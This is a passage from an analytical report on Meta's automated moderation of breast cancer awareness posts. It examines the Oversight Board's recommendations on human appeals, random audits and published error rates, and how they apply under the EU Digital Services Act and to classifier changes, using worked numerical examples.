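The Board based its argument for appeals on the right to an effective remedy under Article 2 of the covenant and on two of the UN Guiding Principles. Under Principle 29, companies should have their own complaint procedures, so that they can deal with grievances early and directly. To be effective under Principle 31, such a procedure should, among other things, be accessible, predictable and transparent, and the company should learn from it.

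By this argument, Meta owed the user a remedy because it had removed a permitted post. The Board can hear only a tiny fraction of the disputes that users send it, so nearly every remedy has to come from Meta's own appeals process. If software also decides the appeal, it may well repeat the mistake that led to the removal.

It is less obvious that a remedy must involve a person. Neither Article 2 nor Principle 31 mentions human reviewers. If a second, independent model corrected more mistakes than hurried reviewers did, users would be better off with the model. Meta defended automation in appeals on roughly these grounds, saying its automated removals were at least as accurate as reviewers' decisions. To support human review, the Board relied on a 2018 report by the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, whose recommendations do not bind companies.

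In its March 2022 update, Meta said it was preparing a message for users whose appeals to the Board had led the company to find a mistake. The message would apologise and tell them that Meta had restored their post because of the appeal. Users whose appeals ended inside Meta would not receive it.

### Fewer reviewers during the pandemic

COVID-19 reduced Meta's review capacity in 2020. A shortage of reviewers can harm users because the company may rely more on software to remove posts while having fewer people to correct the software's mistakes.

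The Board wanted more human review of appeals without any risk to moderators' health, but it did not explain how Meta should achieve both.

Later in 2021 the Board raised the problem again in a case about a Punjabi-language post concerning the RSS, a Hindu nationalist organisation in India. Citing the breast cancer ruling, it asked Meta to restore human review and human appeals to pre-pandemic levels as soon as possible while fully protecting the health of staff and contractors. The Board later recorded in a table of its recommendations that Meta had reported doing this, or had described it as existing practice, but had published nothing to demonstrate it.

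With fewer reviewers, Meta could have raised the score at which its software removes nudity. This would have left more prohibited nudity up, but it would also have reduced wrongful removals and therefore the number of appeals that deserved to succeed. Alternatively, Meta could have kept removing posts at the same rate and left more mistakes uncorrected. The shortage of reviewers meant that Meta could not read every appeal, but it does not justify making users bear all the consequences.

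### Instagram posts restored in 2020

Restoration figures from Monteiro and colleagues suggest how much users lost when they could no longer appeal. Instagram restored 108,300 nudity posts in the first quarter of 2020, but only 3,300 in the second and 3,200 in the third, a drop from about 1,190 a day to about 35.

If users could not appeal at all in the second and third quarters, Meta must have restored those 6,500 pieces of content without an appeal. Suppose it also restored about 3,300 that way in the first quarter. Then about 105,000 of that quarter's restorations, or 97%, came from appeals. On that assumption, Meta found very few of the mistakes that users were finding through its other checks, and most of those mistakes would have stayed uncorrected once appeals stopped.

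But the figures do not measure the total number of mistakes, because many users don't appeal even in normal times. If one in three users whose posts were wrongly removed appealed, and all of them won, 105,000 successful appeals would imply 315,000 wrongful removals, of which 210,000 would go uncorrected even with appeals working normally. Meta would need another method to find those, such as checking a random sample of removals.

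The figures are also better evidence for appeals in general than for human review. They do not separate appeals decided by reviewers from those decided by software, or health posts from other nudity. Some of the restored posts may have broken the rules.

The Brazilian user did manage to appeal in the fourth quarter, so Meta was offering appeals to at least some Instagram users by then.

### One answer with two labels

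In February 2021 Meta replied that anyone could appeal any decision to remove nudity, and that a content reviewer would look at the appeal except when COVID-19 limited Meta's capacity. It also said that reviewers typically handle "the majority of appeals", which is a much weaker statement than the first, since 51% is a majority. It promised to keep assessing the balance between manual and automated review, but announced no change to the appeals process.

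In July Facebook labelled the recommendation "implemented fully" and said it would give no further updates. In the same entry, it clarified that software helped decide which appeals reviewers should see first. When capacity was short, software could also help decide which appeals to send to a reviewer and "which to close without further review".

The exception had also widened from capacity limits "related to COVID-19" in February to limits "such as those related to COVID-19" in July. A shortage of reviewers for any other reason would therefore count too.

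"Implemented fully" was the wrong label, because the Board had asked Meta to ensure that users could appeal to a human, and Meta does not ensure this if software may close appeals whenever reviewers are busy. "Implementing in part" would have been more accurate, since Facebook defined it to cover cases where the company addressed the Board's guidance by a different method from the one the Board specified.

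The Board treated Meta's answer as a refusal. In its decision on a breast self-examination video, which was public by January 2024, it wrote that Meta had "declined to implement this recommendation after assessing feasibility".

Meta does not appear to have announced a change from "implemented" to "declined", and there may not have been one. The Oversight Board keeps its own record of Meta's follow-up, which it introduced in its first annual report, in 2022. One version of the Board's table lists Meta's label and the Board's own rating in separate columns.

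The reason the Board gives for Meta's refusal also points to a difference in labels. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025), a decision on 15 more wrongly removed posts, explains that Meta declined because reviewers already handled most appeals, except when capacity was limited. The words it quotes closely match the explanation Facebook gave in July 2021 for "implemented fully". Most likely, Meta's position stayed the same and the Board classified it differently at some point between 2022 and January 2024.

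It is less clear what "after assessing feasibility" refers to. In February 2021 Meta promised to evaluate whether manual review would make appeals more accurate in certain areas, but its July update gave no results. Meta may have told the Board more in private, since in March 2022 it said it planned to brief it regularly on how it was implementing recommendations, including its research results.

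Meta's terminology was also ambiguous. Under the definitions in its March 2022 update, "no further updates" could mean either that Meta would not implement a recommendation or that it was already doing what the Board wanted.

In March 2026, Meta's page about the case still included the company's February 2021 reply but not the July clarification that software could close some appeals.

### Which appeals software closes

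In July 2021, Facebook did not explain how its software chose which appeals to close. This matters because even a sensible way of saving reviewers' time could exclude posts like the Brazilian one from human review.

Suppose users file 10,000 appeals, 1,000 of them against wrongful removals, and reviewers have time for 4,000. If Meta chooses appeals at random, reviewers will see about 400 of the wrongly removed posts. If software instead gives priority to posts with low violation scores, reviewers might see 700. The ranking would help 300 more users than random selection.

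But the remaining 300 wrongly removed posts have the highest scores, and no reviewer will see them. The Brazilian post would probably have been among them, since its score was apparently high enough for a classifier to remove it without a reviewer. Meta could reduce this problem by reserving some reviewer time for randomly selected appeals, or for appeals in which the user claims an exception.

Meta has not disclosed whether its software ranked appeals by violation score. The July clarification makes it more plausible that nobody looked at the Brazilian user's appeal, because it confirms that Meta could close appeals without human review during the pandemic.

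### When the reviewer is wrong too

A reviewer who reads an appeal may still confirm the mistake, as with the US couple's fundraising pictures. In 2021 Meta's software flagged a post showing a wampum belt, a North American Indigenous art form. The user wanted to raise awareness of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children. One reviewer removed the post under the hate speech policy, and another upheld the removal on appeal, according to Silicon UK's *Facebook Oversight Board Repeats Transparency Demand*. Meta recognised the mistake only when the Board selected the case.

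An explanation from the user might have helped. By March 2022 Meta had tested letting people add context to their appeals, and found that structured feedback might make reviews more accurate. Meta did not describe the format, but it could be as simple as a list of reasons that includes "this post is about health". The Brazilian user could have chosen that reason, and even a reviewer who could not read Portuguese would have known to consider the health exception.

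People trying to evade the nudity rule could choose the same reason, so Meta could not restore posts automatically based on the user's answer. The answer could, however, prompt a reviewer to look for evidence of a health context.

### Article 20 of the Digital Services Act

People in the EU now have a legal right similar to what the Board recommended. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, users can complain to a platform free of charge for at least six months after it removes their content. If the complaint gives sufficient reason to think the removal was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

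This right is broader than the Board's recommendation, because it covers other content rules as well as nudity, and removals by reviewers as well as by software. It also has no exception for limited review capacity, so Meta would violate it if software alone rejected a French user's complaint because reviewers were busy.

Article 20(6) is less clear about what the staff must do. "Supervision" could mean that a person looks at every contested post, or that staff oversee software that prepares most decisions and check only some of its work. The ban on purely automated decisions supports the stricter reading. Even so, a platform might argue that it complies when a reviewer spends two seconds approving the software's recommendation, though such a review would give the user little of what the Board wanted.

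### Fifteen posts from Pink October 2024

The Board's 2025 decision provides more recent evidence of how Meta's appeals work. Meta wrongly removed 15 breast cancer awareness posts that users in 11 countries had shared on Facebook and Instagram in October and November 2024. Six contained illustrations of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four combined photographs with accounts of people's experience of the disease. Meta restored all 15 after the Board pointed them out.

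Users normally have to exhaust Meta's appeals before they can go to the Board, so these posts show that the appeals could still miss clear examples of permitted nudity. We can't infer from them how often nudity appeals fail, because the Board selected the posts after Meta had admitted its mistakes.

The Oversight Board argued that Meta's enforcement might become more accurate if it let users appeal to a human reviewer. This depends on whether reviewers had already read the 15 appeals, which the decision does not record. Under Meta's stated practice, they should have read them unless too few reviewers were available. If there was still a shortage more than four years after the pandemic began, human review might have restored some of the posts. If reviewers read the appeals, they upheld 15 wrongful removals, and Meta needed to give them better guidance or more time.

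Meta's public reply does not settle this. In *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025), the company wrote that it had removed the posts "upon initial review", without mentioning the appeals, and said there would be no further updates.

Six of the 15 cases involved EU countries: Belgium, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Italy and Portugal. Article 20 already applied to Facebook and Instagram in those countries. If Meta followed the law, qualified staff supervised the decisions on those complaints, yet the posts stayed down until the Board intervened.

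## Audits and published error rates

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that users contest, and many users never appeal. The Oversight Board therefore asked Meta to "continuously analyze a statistically representative sample of automated content removal decisions", so that it could reverse its mistakes and learn from them. The Board also wanted Meta to publish how many posts its software removed under each Community Standard, and what proportion of those removals human reviewers later reversed.

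The number of successful appeals can change even when the classifier stays the same. Instagram's restorations of content removed for nudity fell by 97% in the spring of 2020, when users could no longer appeal, so the drop doesn't show a similar fall in the classifier's mistakes.

In a representative sample, the removals to be reviewed are chosen at random. If every automated removal is equally likely to be chosen, the proportion of mistakes in a large sample will be close to the proportion among all automated removals, including those that nobody appealed.

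### Three measures of error

"Error rate" can mean at least three things:

- The share of removals that are wrong is the number of permitted posts removed, divided by all removals. Subtracting it from 100% gives the precision.
- The share of permitted posts removed is the same number of mistakes, divided by all permitted posts, including those left up.
- The share reversed on appeal is the number of successful appeals, divided by all appeals.

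These can differ widely. In the earlier invented population, software removes a million posts, of which 2,000 are permitted breast cancer awareness posts. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 people who posted those appeal, along with 5,000 people whose posts did break the rules, and Meta restores only 400 posts, all of them awareness posts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of removals that are wrong | 2,000 of 1,000,000 removals | 0.2% |
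| Share of permitted posts removed | 2,000 of 2,000 awareness posts | 100% |
| Share reversed on appeal | 400 of 5,500 appeals | 7.3% |

Someone about to post a guide to breast cancer symptoms would want to know what share of permitted posts gets removed, which here is 100%. A company that published only the share of its removals that were wrong could truthfully report that 99.8% were correct.

The share of appealed removals that Meta reverses depends on who appeals. If Meta made appeals more tedious, so that only 100 users with awareness posts and 100 others appealed, and it restored 80 of the awareness posts, the share would rise from 7.3% to 40%, even though the software had made the same mistakes and Meta had corrected fewer of them.

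The audit the Board requested would sample only removed posts, so it would measure only the share of removals that are wrong. To find out what share of permitted awareness posts its software removes, Meta would also have to estimate how many of those posts the software leaves up.

### How many removals to check

If Meta checked a random sample of 1,000 removals from the invented million, the sample would contain two wrongly removed awareness posts on average. Each removal has a 99.8% chance of being correct, so the chance that the sample contains no mistakes is about 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5%. Meta would therefore find no mistakes in roughly one audit out of seven, even though the software removed every awareness post.

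At an error rate of 0.2%, a sample of 10,000 posts would contain about 20 mistakes. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.002 × 0.998), or about 4.5. About 95% of samples fall within two standard deviations of the average, so Meta would usually find between 11 and 29 mistakes. That is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, but at a minute per post the audit would take 167 hours.

Meta could find the problem much faster by taking a separate sample of removals that mention breast cancer. The invented population has 12,000 of these, and one in six is a mistake. A reviewer who checked 25 of them would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake. A random sample of all removals would need about 2,300 posts to give the same chance.

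A single mistake may also look like bad luck. Someone who checks 100 randomly chosen removals a day would find a wrongly removed awareness post about once every five days. If they instead checked 100 removals that mention breast cancer, they would find about 17 on the first day, and the pattern would be hard to miss.

Meta still needs the general sample alongside the separate one, because it has to suspect a problem before it can choose a phrase to search for. Reporting the separate sample's error rate as the overall rate would also make the software look far worse than it is. Meta can correct for this by weighting the results. Removals with the phrase make up 1.2% of the total and a sixth of them are wrong, so these errors account for 0.2% of all removals.

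A search for "câncer de mama" would also have missed the Brazilian post if Meta's software could not read the post's Portuguese title, as the Board believed. Meta could instead sample nudity removals from the accounts of breast cancer charities, or take a larger sample every October, during Breast Cancer Awareness Month. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2021* (2022), Instagram had an influx of breast cancer posts during that month in 2020, and its systems wrongly acted against many of them, including posts from support accounts and individual survivors. Meta wrote that its community had told it that it needed to improve, but did not mention an audit.

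The people who check the sample must also be able to recognise a mistake. Meta describes nudity as "language agnostic" in its *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), which EU law requires, and assigns it to a global pool of about 4,600 reviewers, reasoning that such content generally contains no language. But the Brazilian post included Portuguese text that showed why the rules allowed it. A reviewer who couldn't read the text might have recognised a medical leaflet from its layout, but an audit of the health exception should not depend on that.

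### What became of the audit

Meta did not mention the audit in its six-item response of February 2021. In November it added the Board's wording on the audit to the item about text overlay, labelled the combined item "implementing fully" and "complete", and said there would be no further updates. Meta's explanation described changes to the nudity classifier but no audit. Those changes may reduce mistakes, but someone would still have to check the classifier's decisions to find out whether they did.

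In its table of recommendations, the Oversight Board rated Meta's response to the recommendation on text overlay "comprehensive" and accepted that published information showed Meta had made the change. It rated the response to the audit recommendation "not comprehensive" and placed its implementation in a category for measures that Meta had reported carrying out, or had described as existing work, without publishing information to demonstrate it.

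This category covers two different claims. The Oversight Board was more specific in its later decision on the breast self-examination video, writing that Meta had described the audit as work it already does. That doesn't match Meta's label from November 2021, when Meta had a separate "work Meta already does" category and did not use it for the audit. Meta may have explained its position to the Board privately.

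Meta's claim now has some public support. In its 2025 report on Instagram, Meta wrote that it regularly audits random samples of decisions by both its algorithms and its reviewers. Meta also wrote that before fully launching a new model, it records what the model would have done without acting on the results, and human reviewers assess the accuracy. After launch, Meta says it monitors how often the model acts, how often users appeal and how often those appeals succeed. If these numbers look abnormal, engineers may investigate and send a sample of the model's recent decisions to human reviewers.

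This kind of monitoring is good at detecting a model that suddenly breaks. It is less likely to detect one that has removed breast cancer guides since launch, because appeals would be steady and few compared with those about other nudity. Random audits could detect it if the samples were large enough, but Meta did not give the sample sizes or results, or say whether it restores the wrongly removed posts it finds, which the Board had asked it to do.

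Meta also commissioned the accounting firm EY to audit its enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY concluded that they were "fairly stated, in all material respects", according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). Such an audit can confirm that Meta counted its removals correctly without checking whether the removed posts broke the rules. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) proposes another useful check, comparing Instagram's various disclosures under the Digital Services Act to see whether they agree, but the disclosures could agree even if the moderation decisions were wrong.

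### The proactive rate

When the Board asked for data on automated removals and reversals, Meta asked for more time and pointed out it already published a "proactive rate", which it described as the amount of violating content it finds before people report it. Meta agreed it could add more information about the accuracy of its automated systems.

The proactive rate is the share of posts Meta acted against that its software found before any user reported them. If software found 95 out of 100 such posts first, the rate is 95%, whether all 100 broke the rules or only 50 did. Meta calls these posts "violating content", but it counts a post as violating because it acted against it. Meta's initial, mistaken removal of the Brazilian post would have slightly raised Instagram's proactive rate. The rate also combines posts that software removed with posts that it only flagged for a reviewer.

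In November 2021 Meta reported no substantive progress on the Board's request. It was still looking for a consistent and understandable way to measure automated enforcement, and it blamed the delay partly on other work, including the external audit of its existing figures. It gave a similar answer to the Board's request in the RSS case for error rates by country and language under each Community Standard.

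The Board's undated table lists both requests as "progress reported". The transparency chapter of Meta's appendix on the second half of 2025 has no entry for the breast cancer request, but it does cover a similar one. After suspending Donald Trump's account, Meta received a recommendation to publish figures on account restrictions by region and country. Meta marked that recommendation complete because its EU reports now contained such figures for EU member states. It may have closed the breast cancer request on the same grounds, but those reports don't cover removals in Brazil.

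The appendix also shows that Meta can count wrongful removals when it builds the systems to do so. The Board had asked for error figures on cross-check, a programme that gives some users' posts extra review to prevent mistaken removals. Meta wrote that its data systems could now report the main measures, but it was still validating them before deciding how to publish them.

### Instagram nudity removals in the EU

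Meta's 2025 report comes closest to what the Board wanted. It covers posts removed from Instagram in the EU between January and June 2025, excluding advertisements. Social Media Today has since written about Meta's reports for the first half of 2026, so these are not the newest EU figures. The percentages in the last two rows are calculated from Meta's counts.

| | Adult nudity and sexual activity | All rules |
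|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,702,347 | 14,311,501 |
| Removed by automation | 1,563,704 | 12,325,509 |
| Complaints about removals | 364,143 | 1,494,708 |
| Posts restored after a complaint | 215,448 | 559,393 |
| Restored, as a share of complaints | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Restored, as a share of removals | 12.7% | 3.9% |

Automation accounted for 92% of nudity removals. Nudity made up 12% of all removals but 39% of the posts Meta restored after complaints, so Meta seems unusually likely to reverse nudity removals.

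The 59.2% is much higher than the 21% the Board reported for Instagram nudity appeals in the spring of 2022. The software may have become less accurate, but it is also possible that Meta became more willing to admit mistakes or that users with weak cases stopped appealing. The 2025 figures also cover only the EU.

The 12.7% figure also does not measure how many nudity removals were wrong, because around 1.34 million of them apparently drew no complaint. If 5% of those were wrong, and every restoration corrected a mistake, the total would be about 282,000 wrongful removals, or 16.6%. If removals without complaints were wrong as often as those with complaints, the total would be about a million. The true figure is probably well below that, because people are more likely to complain when they have a good case.

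Some restorations don't correct mistakes. Meta reports in *Corrections and adjustments*, a log of changes to its published data, that it clarified its nudity rule for certain images on Facebook in late 2020 and restored some previously removed posts under the new version. Those posts may have broken the rule that applied when Meta removed them. The EU figures also mix periods, since a complaint or restoration in early 2025 may concern a post removed in 2024.

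The Board asked Meta to publish the number of automated removals under each rule and the proportion of those removals that human review reversed. Meta's report gives only the number. Its complaints table combines removals by software and by people, and does not show who decided the complaints.

If the removals and restorations belong to the same period, Meta restored between 4.9% and 13.8% of the posts removed by automated nudity enforcement. The low figure assumes that Meta restored all 138,643 posts removed by people, which leaves 76,805 restored posts that were removed automatically. The high figure assumes that all 215,448 restored posts were removed automatically. Meta could provide the exact figure by adding one column to its table.

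Meta publishes an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated actions that it later reversed. For Facebook and Instagram combined, across all rules, the rate was 4.1%. Meta calls it a "directionally approximate indicator of accuracy", because some restored posts were not removed in error and some errors are never reversed. For Instagram posts, it also gives rates by language, from 6.1% in Spanish to 22.1% in Danish, with Portuguese at 8.1%. These rates are all higher than the combined figure, so the average depends heavily on what Meta includes in it. Spam alone accounted for more than half of the automated removals of Instagram posts in the EU, and a low reversal rate for spam can keep the overall rate low even if the rate for nudity is high.

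Adding up reversals across platforms makes them even harder to interpret. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presented almost 50 million reversed decisions as a success for users' rights. Each reversal helped a user, but the total could be high because platforms correct their mistakes well or because they make many mistakes.

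### Precision worldwide

In December 2025 Meta began publishing a measure that doesn't depend on appeals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples content it acted against on Facebook or Instagram, has people label each item as violating or not, and estimates the percentage of its actions that were correct. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. This is close to the audit the Board had requested almost five years earlier, but it combines decisions by software with decisions by reviewers. Its stated purpose is also only to measure mistakes, with no promise to reverse them.

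Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives precision, the share of removals that were correct, as more than 87% on Instagram and more than 90% on Facebook, so up to 13% of Instagram removals were wrong. Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on the two platforms. The two measures cover largely the same mistakes, but the second divides them by hundreds of billions of posts and comments, nearly all of which the software had no reason to remove. It is therefore a poor measure of the risk to a breast cancer guide, which shows exactly what the software is designed to detect.

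Meta counted more than 16.2 million false positives on Instagram in the quarter, or about 176,000 a day, according to Nightingale's article *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* for the conservative news site The Post Millennial.

These figures also suggest that appeals leave many mistakes uncorrected. In the EU, Meta restored 3.9% of removed Instagram posts after complaints in the first half of 2025, while its worldwide sample a few months later suggested that up to 13% of removals were wrong. The two figures cover different places and months, so the difference between them doesn't measure the share of mistakes left uncorrected. But one would expect such a gap if most wrongly removed posts are never restored.

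By the end of June 2026, precision had risen to around 92% on Instagram and 91% on Facebook, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). About eight in every hundred Instagram removals were therefore wrong, down from as many as 13 in the third quarter of 2025. False positives briefly more than doubled in late 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to a bug. A half-yearly average may conceal such a rise, which a continuous audit can detect as it happens.

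Precision is more informative than Meta's earlier claims about the number of mistakes. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, but it did not give the number before or after. If Meta removed 1,000 posts a week and 130 removals were wrong, it could cut mistakes by 75% by removing only 250 posts at the same precision. Users would benefit from fewer wrongful removals, but each removal would be just as likely to be wrong as before.

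Estimates of precision still depend on how people label the sample. Meta also uses labelled samples to estimate prevalence, which is how much of the content people see breaks the rules. In March 2026 Meta reported that the estimated prevalence of nudity on Instagram had risen from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and attributed this to changes in reviewer training and procedures that affected the labels. A change in labelling could also move the precision figure. Meta also planned to use AI tools to measure prevalence. If it did the same for precision, the tools might repeat the mistakes of the software they were checking.

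Meta publishes the precision figure for all rules together, so readers can't tell how accurate Instagram's nudity removals or automated removals are. The company's explanation of the measure uses an example of content removed under a single policy, which suggests that Meta could calculate precision for nudity alone. It would need a separate sample to calculate precision for breast cancer posts.

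## What Meta changed in its classifiers and what the evidence shows

Two of Meta's figures concern breast cancer posts specifically. Both count posts that its software sent to human reviewers instead of removing, so they don't show how many of those posts the reviewers left up.

### Three promises and two changes

In February 2021, in reply to the Board's recommendation on text overlay, Meta promised to improve its computer vision signals (the features software extracts from a picture), train its models on more examples, and use more manual review when it was less sure of its automation. The first two changes could make the software more accurate, and the third would give reviewers a chance to catch its mistakes.

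By July, Facebook had launched keyword-based improvements and was developing a second model to predict whether a post that showed nudity also had a health context. In November, Meta reported that it had launched this model in the third quarter and marked the recommendation complete. It wrote that its systems were now "better at leaving up" permitted health-related nudity, but gave no measurements. Meta did not say in either update how many breast cancer posts it had added to its training data.

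The keyword changes are compatible with Meta's argument about evasion, since Meta can use a keyword to send a post to a reviewer without exempting it from the rules. Meta did not publish the keywords or the languages they covered, and a list that included "breast cancer" but not the Portuguese "câncer de mama" would not have helped the Brazilian post.

### How a second model can change a removal

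A health-context model can replace the average chance that an exception applies with an estimate for the particular post.

Suppose the first model estimates a 99% probability that a picture shows nudity, and health is the only exception that could apply. With the earlier illustrative thresholds of 0.95 for removal and 0.60 for review, the outcome depends on the second model's estimate.

| Estimated chance of a permitted health context | Chance that the post breaks the rule | Result |
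|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.97 | Software removes it |
| 30% | 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.69 | A reviewer decides |
| 80% | 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.20 | Software leaves it up |

Meta could also use the second model to send every post with a health score above a certain level to a reviewer, however high its nudity score. A company worried about evasion might prefer this design, because a person would still see a pornographic picture disguised as a health post. Meta wrote only that the new model would "contribute more detail to the original system", which fits either design. If the software also leaves some posts up without review, Meta's published figures omit them and understate the benefit.

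The second model also makes mistakes. The hypothetical population contains 2,000 awareness posts and 998,000 posts that break the rules. If the model recognises 70% of the awareness posts and mistakes 1% of the prohibited posts for health posts, it sends reviewers 1,400 awareness posts and 9,980 prohibited ones, so only 12% of the posts they see are permitted. If it mistakes only 0.1% of the prohibited posts, that share rises to 58%. The model sends the same 1,400 awareness posts in both cases, but the total sent for review falls from 11,380 to about 2,400, so a larger number of reviewed posts can mean that the model is worse.

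### Whether the July 2021 text change was a separate one

In its later account of the recommendation's impact, Meta describes a change that identifies breast cancer context "via text" and dates its deployment on Instagram to July 2021. The description resembles the keyword changes, but Facebook had already reported in its July update that it launched those "in the first part of this year". The July date is consistent with the health-context model, which Meta launched in the third quarter.

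In *Educational posts about ovulation* (2023), a decision on two other health posts, the Oversight Board wrote that Meta had enhanced an existing text-overlay classifier and deployed a new image-based health classifier. The text-overlay classifier is most likely the one Meta improved with keywords, and the image-based classifier is most likely the second model from the 2021 updates. The Board's *Q1 2023 Transparency Report* (2023) dates the enhancements to July 2021. That date fits the health-context model. It also fits the keyword changes if Meta introduced them in stages or later gave the Board a single date for all the changes.

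The July text change could instead have been a third change, but then Meta would have had an obvious reason to mention it in November, when it explained why it considered the recommendation complete.

The later accounts mention only Instagram. The 2021 updates refer to Meta's automated systems without naming a platform, so it is unclear whether Facebook received the same improvements.

Under the new system, the text classifier might have detected the Brazilian post's title, and if that failed, the image classifier might have recognised the picture as a medical leaflet from its eight labelled photographs. Meta could have tested this by running the picture through the new system, but has not published such a test.

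### The 2,500 posts

Meta's published result covers 25 February to 27 March 2023. Meta says the text improvements contributed to 2,500 pieces of content that its software would previously have removed being sent to human review in that time.

This is evidence that the change had an effect. It also matches Meta's promise to use more manual review, and reviewing 2,500 posts at a minute each would take only about 42 hours. But Meta did not publish what the reviewers decided. If 80% of the posts were permitted and reviewers judged them all correctly, the change saved 2,000 posts. If only 10% were permitted, it saved 250, and the other 2,250 were prohibited posts that software could have removed without human review. The health-context example shows that a share near 10% is quite possible when prohibited posts greatly outnumber permitted ones.

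Meta also left out how many permitted breast cancer posts its software still removed. The table shows how much this matters, using two invented numbers for the posts the change missed.

| Permitted share of the 2,500 | Posts saved | Share saved if software still removed 500 | Share saved if software still removed 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 80% | 9% |
| 10% | 250 | 33% | 1% |

Meta's figure could reflect a change that saved four out of five awareness posts from removal, or one that saved about one in a hundred. The Board acknowledged that the figure was "difficult to contextualize" without a denominator when it first announced the result in a summary of its *2022 Annual Report*.

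The text change diverted about 83 posts a day in early 2023. By comparison, automation removed about 1.56 million Instagram posts for nudity in the EU in the first half of 2025, or roughly 8,600 a day. If automation was removing at least that many a day worldwide in early 2023, the change affected less than 1% of Instagram's automated nudity removals. Even a successful change would affect only a small share, because breast cancer posts are a small part of all nudity.

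Meta chose a quiet time of year for its measurement. Measuring in October 2022 would have captured the yearly surge in breast cancer posts, the period that matters most to people running awareness campaigns.

### What a comparison would need

To count the posts that its software "would have previously" removed, Meta must have estimated what the old system would have done. Meta did not explain its method, but it may have run the old classifier in the background on the same posts without acting on the results. That is a sound way to count diverted posts, but it does not measure what happened to them afterwards, or how many would have been restored on appeal under the old system.

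A better test would take a random sample of posts that contain nudity and mention breast cancer, and have trained reviewers decide which ones the health exception allows. Meta could then calculate what share of the allowed posts each system would have removed. It wouldn't have to keep removing awareness posts to run the test, because it would record the old system's decisions without enforcing them.

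The Board had better evidence of impact from another recommendation. It had asked Meta to allow "Marg bar Khamenei", a slogan used by Iranian protesters that literally means "Death to Khamenei". After Meta agreed in January 2023, the Board compared the posts people could see from the same public pages, groups and accounts before and after the change. On Instagram, posts with the slogan rose by nearly 30%. The Board thought Meta's change was very likely the cause, although events in Iran could also have affected how often people used the slogan.

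The Board could have tried something similar for breast cancer by counting posts from the same clinics and charities in October 2020 and October 2021. The count would still have missed anyone who stopped posting after a removal, and changes in how much the charities posted could have distorted it.

### A further 1,000 posts, and a total of 3,500

According to the Oversight Board, the image-based health classifier contributed to another 1,000 pieces of content going to human review between 21 March and 18 April 2023. All the objections to the first figure also apply to this one.

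The Board later added the two figures together but gave inconsistent dates. Its decision on the ovulation posts gave the total as 3,500 pieces of content "over 30 days in 2023", while its *2023 Annual Report*, finalised in May 2024, spread the same total over two 30-day periods. The second version is closer, though the periods overlapped by a week and one was slightly shorter than 30 days. As a monthly rate, 3,500 is still about right. At 83 posts a day for the text change and about 34 for the image classifier, the two would divert roughly 3,500 posts in 30 days, provided Meta did not count any post under both.

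More importantly, the Board changed its description of what the number measured. In the transparency report, it accurately described the number as content that Meta sent for human review. In the annual report, it described "breast cancer posts" that had escaped automatic removal, which is still accurate if every post was about breast cancer. The same report also included breast cancer awareness among the "important expression" that the Board's work had kept from being "unnecessarily removed". That is probably true of some of the 3,500 posts, but Meta's figures don't show how many.

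By May 2025 the Oversight Board cited only the 1,000 figure, as evidence for the text improvements and the health classifier together. It wrote that Meta's work had "reportedly" been preventing enforcement errors. The word "reportedly" is appropriate because the Board was still relying on a count of reviews.

### More review as a measure of success

The Board had asked that posts about breast cancer symptoms not be "wrongly flagged for review", but Meta's evidence of success is that it sent thousands more posts for review. On a literal reading of the Board's request, every permitted post among them was wrongly flagged.

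That reading is too strict, because most of the Board's other recommendations on automation were meant to bring people into the process. Sending a post to a reviewer serves that purpose even though it doesn't match the wording.

But a reviewer may see less of the post than its audience does. In a 2025 case about eating disorders, the Oversight Board recorded that Meta's software had flagged the third image in a carousel, a post with several pictures that users swipe through. The reviewers could see only that image, and Meta removed it but left the rest of the carousel up. A breast cancer guide posted as a carousel might have its title on the first slide and an uncovered nipple on the third. Reviewers who saw only the third slide might not see the words that caused the post to be sent for review.

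The recommendation as worded therefore describes a better outcome than the one Meta measured. Software that recognised a breast cancer guide with enough confidence to leave it up without human review would save reviewers time and avoid the risk of a reviewer removing it by mistake. Meta may have achieved this for some posts, but it has not published a count.

The Board nevertheless put the recommendation in its highest category, for changes that Meta has demonstrated through published information. By May 2024 this category contained 45 of the Board's 266 recommendations, according to the Board. A recommendation qualifies if Meta did what the Board asked, with no target for how well the change must work, and here the Board had asked Meta only to "improve" its detection. The rating is defensible on those terms, because Meta described two specific changes and reported that they affected real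 posts. It does not establish that Meta solved the problem, and the Board wrote in 2025 that errors continued to hinder people trying to raise awareness of the disease.

### A video from 2014

A Facebook user in Spain posted an animated guide to breast self-examination in April 2014. Meta removed it nine years later, around two years after improving its classifiers. The Oversight Board published its *Breast Self-Exam* decision on 18 December 2023.

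A text-based fix could have recognised this post fairly easily. The user had typed a caption explaining that the video taught women to check for breast cancer every month, so the software didn't need to read any words in the picture. This made the caption easier to process than the title of the Brazilian post, provided the system covered the caption's language.

However, the fix might not have been running on Facebook, because Meta's later account and the Board's reports describe it as an Instagram improvement. If Meta limited it to Instagram, it left the same error uncorrected on Facebook, which enforced the same nudity rule.

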